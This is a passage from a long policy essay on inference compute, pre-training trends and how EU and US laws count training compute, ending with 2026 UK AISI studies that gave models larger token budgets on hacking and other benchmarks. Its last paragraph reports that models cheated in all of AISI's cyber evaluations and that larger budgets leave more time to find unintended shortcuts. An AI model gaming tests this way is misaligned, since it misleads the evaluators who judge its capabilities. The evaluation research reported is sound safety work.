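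| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the extra 28 points took up to 30 times as many tokens. The 92% for the AIME problems may be too high, because a straight line fits poorly when a score is close to 0% or 100%. Ord thought that a curved line would still show most of the gain coming from longer reasoning. A larger problem is that all three results come from one pair of models. He wanted to make the same comparison between successive generations of reasoning models, but people outside the companies don't have the data.

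The shares also depend on what counts as a gain from RL. The older model probably could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, because it lacked the training that taught its successor to reason at length. When OpenAI gave GPT-4o 64 attempts at each AIME problem, its score rose by only about four points. Ord agrees that RL made the longer reasoning possible. His percentages are therefore most useful as a measure of how much of the improvement requires extra inference each time a user runs the model. They also show how much a tester could miss by allowing only short answers.

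Users may not have to keep paying for the extra inference, because it can also produce training data. A company can let a model reason at length, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model on them. The next model may then solve the same problems with fewer tokens. An ability that needs extra tokens one year could be built into the model the next, so a single comparison from early 2025 is weak evidence about later models.

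The fall in prices on ARC-AGI-1 is consistent with this, although cheaper chips and training on similar puzzles could also explain it. Ord's deployment scenario depends on how quickly companies can cheaply offer abilities that first required expensive reasoning, and on whether users then spend the savings on harder tasks.

### Pre-training after 2024

Ord wrote in October 2025 that the scaling-up of pre-training had "stalled out", much as news reports had suggested a year earlier. He based this partly on GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released early in 2025. He told 80,000 Hours that the model used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and that OpenAI found the results disappointing and soon announced plans to withdraw the model.

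GPT-5 seemed to confirm the change. Each earlier GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* At that rate GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, but it used less than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI explained GPT-5 differently, saying that OpenAI was under pressure to release a model quickly, partly because Anthropic's models had been better at coding. Post-training a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time or too much compute for experiments, so OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller one. If so, GPT-5 shows that RL was the better investment for OpenAI in 2025, but not that larger pre-training runs had stopped working. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute again.

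Later figures from Kaplan support this view. As reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), they show the following capability scores:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower | 137 |
| o1 | about the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | about the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model but scored ten points above GPT-4o, so larger-scale pre-training apparently still helped. However, o3 gained 22 points without that larger scale, so OpenAI could reasonably have been disappointed with GPT-4.5 even if the scaling laws still held.

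The best evidence on pre-training since then comes from OpenAI. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pre-training losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He calls the measure log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the correct token. A later model had a log-perplexity of about 0.76, or a typical probability of about 47%. OpenAI said that models at around that level had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

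Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. Pre-training then improved rapidly, starting with GPT-5.3.

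The reports of a slowdown were therefore mostly right about OpenAI's released models until the end of 2025, but pre-training had not reached its limit.

Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI used a small set of text from its own code, and newer models may predict code better because their training focuses on it more. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured open models' losses on code, web pages and other text, and his main result hardly changed with the type of text. That makes Ord's explanation less likely, although OpenAI's models may differ.

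A lower loss can come from more compute, better data or better training methods, and Raschka noted that OpenAI's chart does not show how much compute each model used. Other estimates suggest that training runs have grown. In February 2025, xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The highest estimate in Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's figures, is now about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released that model in September 2026, so Epoch AI was probably right about GPT-6. But the estimate covers all training, so it does not show how much of the increase went into pre-training.

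Better data has also mattered a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. The newer data had the same effect as using 12 times more compute, while the newer methods had the same effect as using 3.7 times more. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, tens of millions of times less than GPT-6 Astra, so the proportions may differ for frontier models.

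Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that were the most capable available at the time. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the totals include RL and other post-training. A commenter there noted that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, because the claim covers only "most" models.

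Neither McCandlish's statement nor the estimate for GPT-6 Astra divides the total between pre-training and RL. Ivanov indirectly estimated how much progress now comes from outside pre-training by examining 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same pre-training loss, scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. About half of the progress (range 35% to 75%) therefore came from something other than better pre-training, such as more RL or longer reasoning. Ivanov warned that the result may not apply to closed models, whose developers have far more compute for RL.

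## 2025 and 2026: how laws count compute

Under EU law, inference compute counts towards the training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP if a developer uses it during training, but not if customers use it afterwards. For example, the compute for a million attempts at a problem counts if the model generates them during an RL run, but not if customers request them from the finished model, even though the chips do the same work.

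The EU AI Act gives little detail on how to calculate total compute. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* gives more. The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the Act's duties for these models began to apply. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

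### What counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP

The general rule is that a developer should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including anything that directly contributes to updating its parameters. The Commission thought training methods were changing too quickly for a complete list, but gave examples of what to include and leave out. Together with the general rule, they give these results:

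| Use of compute | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Updating the parameters in RL | Yes |
| Generating attempts for RL | Almost certainly |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one | Yes |
| Training the larger "parent" model used in distillation | No |
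| Training a reward model, which scores attempts in RL | No |
| Safety tests and experiments that only teach the developer's staff something | No |
| Running the finished model for users | No |

The annex does not mention RL by name. Updating the parameters clearly counts, and generating the attempts very probably does too, since the model learns from them much as it would from private synthetic data. In the Commission's example for synthetic data, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. By the same reasoning, failed attempts in an RL run count too. It is less clear whether scoring the attempts counts. Training a reward model does not, but the general rule seems to include running one, because that helps shape the new model's capabilities.

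The Commission excluded publicly accessible synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. A developer close to the threshold could therefore lower its total by publishing the data it has generated. Most companies should be reluctant to do this because their competitors could then use the data too.

Developers can estimate the total from the hardware or from the model's design. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. With the figures the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100 chip (989 trillion operations per second at 50% utilisation), 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 23 days. The design method multiplies 6 by the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D). This works for pre-training but can undercount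 RL, because it leaves out the 2N FLOP needed to generate each token, and a developer may generate many tokens it never trains on.

An estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold, could therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above it, and still be within the margin.

A developer must first estimate the model's training compute before the main pre-training run, and the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission starts when the developer learns that the model will cross the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep monitoring total compute throughout development. This monitoring matters because a company may scale up RL months after pre-training ends. The Commission treats everything a company builds on one pre-training run as the same model, even if the company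 sells later versions under new names, so the RL compute for successive versions adds up.

The same rule can delay enforcement. If a model was on the EU market before 2 August 2025, its developer has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. The European Commission accepts, in its published answers to questions about the Act, that this grace period may also cover a new release. A company could therefore add a lot of RL to an old pre-trained model in 2026, release a much more capable version, and possibly have until August 2027 to comply.

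### Distilled and modified models

The total for a distilled "student" model includes the compute used to train it and, if the training data are private, the compute the larger parent model used to generate them. It excludes the compute used to train the parent, which is usually far larger and is the main reason the student can perform well.

Under a different rule, the European Commission treats a company that modifies another developer's model as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. Its usual test is whether the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training. The Commission expects this to exempt most fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning runs are getting bigger. Cursor used more compute for post-training than pre-training had taken, and a company that did the same to another developer's model would be well over the threshold.

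The Commission's one-third rule oddly allows a company to push a model over the EU threshold without counting as a provider. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and adds 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of RL. The total is now 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the threshold, but the addition is less than a third of the original compute, and the original developer had no part in the change. The same can happen with any model originally trained with between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

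A company that knows how much compute the original model took may also have a much higher limit than one that does not. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit is a third of that, about 1.7 × 10²⁶. If the company doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of the EU threshold, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is fifty times lower. The Commission made the rule relative to the original compute because a given modification takes more compute on a larger model. That is reasonable for ordinary fine-tuning, but 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP is enough for an RL run as large as the one Ord estimated for Grok 4. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that a smaller change was significant.

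### Models below the threshold

The legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. Read literally, the Act covers a model as soon as it has such capabilities, however little compute its training took. But the Commission does not expect developers of models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP to notify it or follow the safety rules unless it has designated their model as posing systemic risk.

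The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII, only one of which concerns compute, according to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025). The Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, so designation is the part of EU law best suited to a model that becomes dangerous through long agent runs. The developer's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

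Even with unlimited staff, the Commission might not designate some dangerous models. It compares each model with the most advanced models of the time, and says explicitly that this is not a fixed level. The ability to break into a hospital's network is still dangerous when newer models can do something worse. So a model with little training compute that needs a large token budget to do what the best models did two years earlier may be dangerous but not advanced enough to designate.

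Ord worried that companies could make rapid progress with models they had not put on the market. The guidelines partly address this, because a company planning to sell a model may have to notify the Commission before training it. Internal use can also count as placing a model on the market, at least if it is essential to a product or service the company offers in the EU, or affects people's rights there. It is unclear whether this covers a model that a company uses only to train its successor.

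### The definitions in US law

President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations but did not explain how to count fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, thought this left unclear whether, and how much, fine-tuning counted towards the threshold.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, is clearer. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification by the developer. It does not count the compute that customers use to run the model. Developers of frontier models must publish certain information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

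New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its threshold was similar, at 10²⁶ operations, but the compute also had to cost more than $100 million. That version did not list RL or fine-tuning separately, so a court would have had to decide what "trained" included. It did not count deployment inference either. Unlike California's law, it expressly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it to follow California's law more closely.

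Some leading models now fall below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, even when the count includes RL. If McCandlish's figures are right, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were not frontier models under California's definition, including some that were the most capable available. Anthropic may still have to follow the law because of other, larger models, but the duties that apply to each new frontier model would not cover the models below the threshold.

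### Three invented models

The differences between the EU and California rules are easier to see with examples.

Model A is the 70-billion-parameter model from the first section, trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A well-funded group uses it to look for ways into a computer network, making 10,000 attempts of 50 million tokens each.

Model B has 100 billion parameters (N) and used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in pre-training. In RL it generates 6 trillion tokens, which takes 2 × N FLOP per token, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ in all. The developer discards two-thirds of these tokens and trains on the other 2 trillion at 6 × N FLOP per token, which takes another 1.2 × 10²⁴.

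Model C is a student model with 20 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its parent model, which has 500 billion active parameters and took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, generated 2 trillion of those tokens. Training the student took 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and generating the data took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Model | Total under the EU rules (FLOP) | Above the EU threshold? | Above California's threshold? |
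|---|---|---|---|
| A, run with a huge budget | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| B, with extensive RL | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| C, distilled | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

Only Model B exceeds the EU's threshold, and no model exceeds California's. If the developer did not have to count the compute used to generate the attempts, Model B's total would be 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU's threshold. A version that used ten times as much compute at every stage would total 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP and exceed both thresholds. Without RL, that version would total 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below California's threshold.

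Adding the group's 10,000 attempts to Model A's training compute would not bring the model under the rules. The attempts take about 7 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1% of the training total, so the sum would still be far below 10²⁵. Customers would have to process about 26 trillion more tokens to reach the threshold, and a popular chatbot could do that through short, harmless conversations. A law that simply added deployment inference to training compute would measure how much people use a model, but the danger depends on how much compute somebody can use on one task.

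Model C is also far from the threshold, and publishing the parent's data would reduce its total to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Model C would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP only if the parent generated about 8.8 trillion tokens. The New York legislature's 2025 version, which named distillation, would probably not have covered Model C either. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10²⁵ operations, the training and data together would cost about $2.2 million, less than half the law's minimum cost.

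The European Commission could still designate Model A or Model C, but it would first have to find out what Model A can do with a large amount of inference compute.

DeepSeek's R1 fell below the EU threshold. According to *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 ICML poster by Caparelli Piochi, R1 took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, yet it matched the results OpenAI had reported for o1. Caparelli Piochi uses R1 to show that extended inference can make a model more capable than its training compute would suggest. But R1 also owed its results to RL, which counts towards the threshold. R1 shows that the EU threshold can miss a strong reasoning model, though it is weaker evidence of what happens when users raise a finished model's inference budget.

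### The dispute over the EU threshold

The political dispute has mostly been about whether the threshold covers too many models. In July 2025, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and did not want to tie the change to its wider plans to simplify EU digital law.

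In October 2025, the Commission's research centre published an outside study of the threshold by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. They proposed regular reviews, with ongoing assessment by regulators and expert groups, so that the threshold could change as the technology changed.

The review then became one of the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to an internal note seen by the news service MLex and cited in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026). The criteria for systemic risk had lower priority in the note, though it was unclear whether the Commission had postponed them beyond 2026. New criteria would address Models A and C better than a new compute figure would, because the Act allows the Commission to add benchmarks and other indicators of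 capability.

By April, the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that dozens of models were likely to pass it in the following months and that experts and EU governments had called for an update. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act from 27 July, did not change the article containing the threshold. In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed 10²⁵ FLOP as the figure in force.

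Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would make the Commission's work easier, but it would remove Model B from automatic coverage and do nothing about Models A and C. A 10²⁵ model is no longer close to the frontier, and a higher threshold would let officials spend their time on models that are. However, better methods and larger inference budgets have made models at 10²⁵ more capable than they were when legislators chose the number. The choice depends on whether the rules should cover the most advanced models or every model above a certain level of danger, and the Act's definition of systemic risk suggests they should cover the most advanced.

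### Changing which models the rules cover

One possible fix is a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training was worth about ten times as much pre-training, which suggests a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. That would cover R1 and all three invented models, assuming the student in Model C had learned to reason at length. The main drawback is that it would also cover many other models. Most leading developers now train their models to reason, so a threshold for reasoning models would soon be close to a general one, while some governments are asking to cover fewer models. Regulators would also have to define reasoning training precisely enough that developers could not avoid the lower threshold by calling their training something else.

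The EU could rely more on designation by capability, which can cover a model regardless of its training compute but requires staff and test results. From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office could demand documents, run evaluations and ask for access to models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible had 36 staff. The Digital Omnibus provided for adequate resources for the office, subject to the normal budget process, but also made it responsible for many AI systems that companies build on their own models. A team of that size could not test every model below 10²⁵ FLOP with a large testing budget, so it would need a way to choose which models to test.

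According to Ansari's summary, Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to close four loopholes that let a developer stay below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model into a larger one, and using more inference compute than usual. The Commission's guidelines address much of the first three because they count fine-tuning and the earlier training of any parameters that a developer reuses. The one-third rule still leaves room for one company to modify another's model. Better counting of training compute cannot close the fourth loophole, because extra inference needs no further training.

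Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan have proposed that governments regulate companies instead of individual models. The rules would apply to a company based on its characteristics, such as how much it spends on AI research and development. They would cover all its work, including unreleased models and experiments with large inference budgets, however it divided its compute between pre-training, RL and inference. California's revenue condition is a limited version of this idea, but it applies only to companies that have also trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold.

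Regulating companies would cover Model C if a large developer had made it, but not if a small start-up had. It would do little about Model A if the group running it had downloaded the parameters, and it could burden a company that spends heavily on AI but builds nothing dangerous. It is probably most useful for addressing the internal progress that worried Ord, since only a few companies can afford to train frontier models and they hold most of the relevant information.

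MIRI's proposed international agreement limits training as a whole to 10²⁴ FLOP and sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training. A separate limit makes sense if countries already have powerful pre-trained models, because a small amount of RL could make one of them much more capable without adding noticeably to its total compute. Model B's RL used 24 times the proposed post-training limit. However, the agreement would be very restrictive. It would prohibit larger runs altogether rather than just require the resulting models to be examined, so both Model A and Model B would be illegal. Inspectors would also have to tell pre-training from post-training, which is difficult when developers mix reasoning data into both. The limits also wouldn't restrict how long users could run permitted models.

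### Regulating how people run models

Caparelli Piochi proposes three reforms, which EU officials could add to the Code of Practice that developers can follow to show compliance:

- A developer would declare the largest reasoning budget a user can choose for a single call to the model. Signed technical specifications and logs would let an auditor check the figure.
- Dangerous-capability evaluations would include the largest budget available to users.
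- In high-risk uses, developers would keep full records of the model's reasoning and let auditors see them on request.

None of these needs a research breakthrough, and the second would address a model that passes a small-budget test but becomes dangerous with more compute. But the declared budget applies to one call, and an agent can make hundreds of calls on one task. If the maximum is 100,000 tokens per call, an agent that makes 500 calls can use 50 million tokens, and someone making repeated attempts could use far more. To learn what Model A could do, testers would need to set a budget for the whole task and for the number of attempts.

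*The Inference Gap* also suggests that agents can use far more compute in total than it took to train the model. That is true only over a very large number of tasks, since a task of 50 million tokens takes about a millionth of Model A's training compute.

Caparelli Piochi acknowledges other limits. A developer that releases a model's parameters cannot control how people run it, so it could only publish a recommended or tested budget. The reforms do not cover distillation. Logs of a model's reasoning are useful only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer, which researchers cannot yet guarantee. Keeping full logs would also create a large store of sensitive information about users.

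Ansari examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference itself. For 15 of them, a major provider already has some of the necessary technology in commercial use. However, Ansari rated none of the 20 as adequate against a well-resourced state that ran the models itself. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards inside a model, though controls on the platform around it may survive. The ratings are partly a matter of judgement. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms and gave exactly the same rating as Ansari for five.

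One such approach would make cloud companies check who their customers are, as banks do. These checks are easier for training, where a few identifiable customers reserve many chips for weeks, than for inference, where software may send huge numbers of small requests. Checking individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy, which was Ball's main objection to regulating inference. The approach would not cover people who run small models on their own hardware.

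### The case for keeping a training threshold

Ansari concludes that training thresholds are still necessary as a first filter, though not sufficient. Unlike capability tests, they can be applied before a model exists. The case for them is also stronger in one way now that the EU and California count RL, which Heim and Koessler recommended leaving out. The totals therefore include more of the work that makes recent models capable, and a threshold that ignored RL would miss Model B.

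The filter also places a fairly small burden on the developer when it picks out a harmless model. In the EU, the developer can present evidence that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models, such as benchmark results or forecasts based on scaling laws. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission regards these as a way to manage the risk and not as proof that there is none. The developer must still follow the safety rules while the Commission considers the evidence.

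Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training compute scored higher at the same number of tokens. This supports examining those models first, but it doesn't justify ignoring the rest. Regulators could reserve part of their testing effort for models below the threshold, chosen for their hacking or biology results or their high download counts, and test them with the budget a determined attacker could afford. Under current EU rules, a worrying result could lead to designation, but only if the Commission found the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

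## March to July 2026: the same models tested with larger budgets

Most tests of hacking ability stop a model after a set number of tokens or steps. This keeps the test affordable and lets testers compare models on equal terms. Until late 2025, the limit made little difference to the results, because many models lost track of long tasks or could not recover from mistakes. Between March and July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published several studies in which it raised the limit, often by ten times or more, and the same models solved more tasks.

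### Hacking tasks with 50 million tokens

AISI and the security company Irregular each tested models released up to November 2025 on some of their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step of acting and seeing the result. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March, reported that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allowed. Older models gained less. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, no attempt succeeded until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

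Success rates rose by about the same number of points each time the budget doubled. AISI gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold. The budget in this example grows 25-fold, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points.

With the limit at 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of its 71 short hacking challenges would cost about $3,550 per model.

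Irregular proposed choosing a token budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The lowest cost per success is useful for judging whether an attack makes economic sense, but testing only at that budget can understate what a model can do. For example, if an attempt costs $2 and succeeds 20% of the time with 10 million tokens, and costs $10 and succeeds 40% of the time with 50 million, the cost per success is $10 at the smaller budget and $25 at the larger one. A tester who stopped at the smaller budget would measure a 20% success rate and miss that the model can reach 40%, and somebody attacking a valuable target would pay the $25.

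### Seven benchmarks

The March results covered only hacking, and AISI warned that they might not apply to other kinds of work. In June, McFadyen and colleagues published results for 12 models on seven benchmarks, but did not test all 12 on any one benchmark. They tested three Claude Opus models and three GPT-5 models on five of the benchmarks under the same conditions. For hacking, they reused earlier results from ten models on the 71 short challenges and from five models on The Last Ones, the simulated attack with 32 milestones.

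On the five main benchmarks, each model made ten attempts at each task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In five attempts, McFadyen and colleagues told the model only that its answer had been saved. In the other five, they told it whether each answer was correct, and the attempt ended after a correct one. An attempt also ended if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. They counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one.

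They then compared the scores at their own limits with the scores at the budgets other testers usually allow. The last column below divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's budget | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
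| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's limit was only 37% above the highest budget in common use, so its gain looks close to zero. Relative to that increase, the gain was nearly as large as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. The figure of 9.2 is rough because it comes from such a narrow range. On HealthBench, the budget rose more than 600-fold, but every model had reached a plateau within the usual 16,000 tokens.

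The FrontierMath result is less certain than it appears in the table, because the researchers used only 12 problems. A gain of 11.7 points means solving between one and two more problems, and the gain varied widely between models. The newer models may also have been trained on some of the public problems.

On SWE-Bench Pro, most attempts ended long before the model ran out of tokens. Without feedback, 92% ended because the model kept giving the same answer, and 8% because it had used its whole budget. The plateau therefore shows that the models stopped producing new answers under this set-up. Software that prompted them to try a different approach might have got better results from the same 30 million tokens.

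Hacking scores kept rising for longer. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on the short challenges, and three of the five were still improving at 100 million on The Last Ones. The other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seemed unable to get any further, and Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the attack.

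### One point or 25%?

In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. The June gains on the same benchmarks were much smaller, at 1.3 and 0.3 points.

The June comparison starts at the top of the usual range, which is 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, while the July comparison starts at 1 million. Most of the improvement came between 1 million tokens and the June starting points, so the June figures don't include it.

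The June and July figures may also use different units. AISI did not explain whether 25% meant percentage points or a relative increase. Its July figure for mathematics and academic questions was about 22%, almost twice the June gains of about 12 points, so the July percentages are probably relative. The models averaged about 66% on the two software benchmarks at the largest budgets. If 25% was a relative increase, the models scored about 53% with 1 million tokens, a difference of 13 points.

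How much a test misses depends on its limit. TerminalBench's limits are in minutes, which McFadyen and colleagues converted to tokens. The longest limit, 3.3 hours, came to about 7.3 million tokens, but the median task allows only 15 minutes. A TerminalBench run with default limits is therefore often much closer to the July starting point than to the June one.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

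A newer model can score higher because it solves harder tasks, because it succeeds more often on the same tasks, or because it needs fewer tokens and finishes before the limit. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately as reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves at least twice, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed on tasks within the model's reach, and efficiency is the number of output tokens it uses to solve those tasks.

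Their estimates imply the following changes between the oldest and newest model on each benchmark, for a task of average difficulty:

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking challenges | +49 points | +22 points | 75% fewer |
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | no clear change |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | 33% fewer |
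| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | no clear change | 49% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | 19% fewer |

The efficiency change could be misleading, because a newer model's average includes harder tasks that the older one never solved. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on tasks every model could solve. On 27 such hacking challenges, the newest model still used about 60% fewer tokens than the oldest.

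Better efficiency helps a model under a small budget, so a fixed-budget test detects some of this progress. It is worst at detecting when a model can solve new tasks, since these tend to be harder and often need more tokens. A tester with a small budget could see a new model solve familiar challenges faster but miss that it can also solve challenges that earlier models couldn't.

AISI concluded that newer models gain more from large budgets. The evidence for this is strong in hacking, where scores rose more steeply with extra tokens for each newer model, with almost no exceptions. McFadyen and colleagues found the same tendency on FrontierMath and TerminalBench but little or none on the other three benchmarks in the table. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

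Newer models usually gained less from splitting a budget across several attempts. With the same total number of tokens, ten short attempts beat one long attempt by 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam but by only 3 on FrontierMath, where they did better only when the total budget was about 9 million tokens or more. Three of the newest models did better there with a single long attempt even at 10 million tokens. A tester who runs a model ten times with a small budget may therefore miss tasks it could solve in one long run.

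### Who tells the model that it is right?

Some of the June scores depended on feedback that a real user might not be able to give. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit further answers added 25 points when the researchers told it whether each answer was correct, but 9 when they did not. For a user without an answer key, the 8.3-point gain that McFadyen and colleagues measured without feedback is a better guide to the value of a larger budget than the 15.5-point gain with feedback.

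Even the lower figure is somewhat generous, because an attempt counted as a success if the model gave the correct answer at any point. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The results for serial and parallel scaling held under every scoring rule, so the choice of rule affects the scores more than it affects the measured effect of the budget.

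Feedback is more realistic in hacking, where an attacker can test an exploit. But the researchers had only runs with feedback on the two hacking benchmarks, so they could not measure how much it contributed. Failed attempts also had no consequences. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, describes the institute's simulated networks as small and undefended, with the attacker already inside. On a defended network, a model that uses 100 million tokens trying attacks might set off an alarm long before it succeeds.

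Cheating may account for some successes too. On 21 July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model with a larger budget has more time to find a shortcut the testers did not intend.

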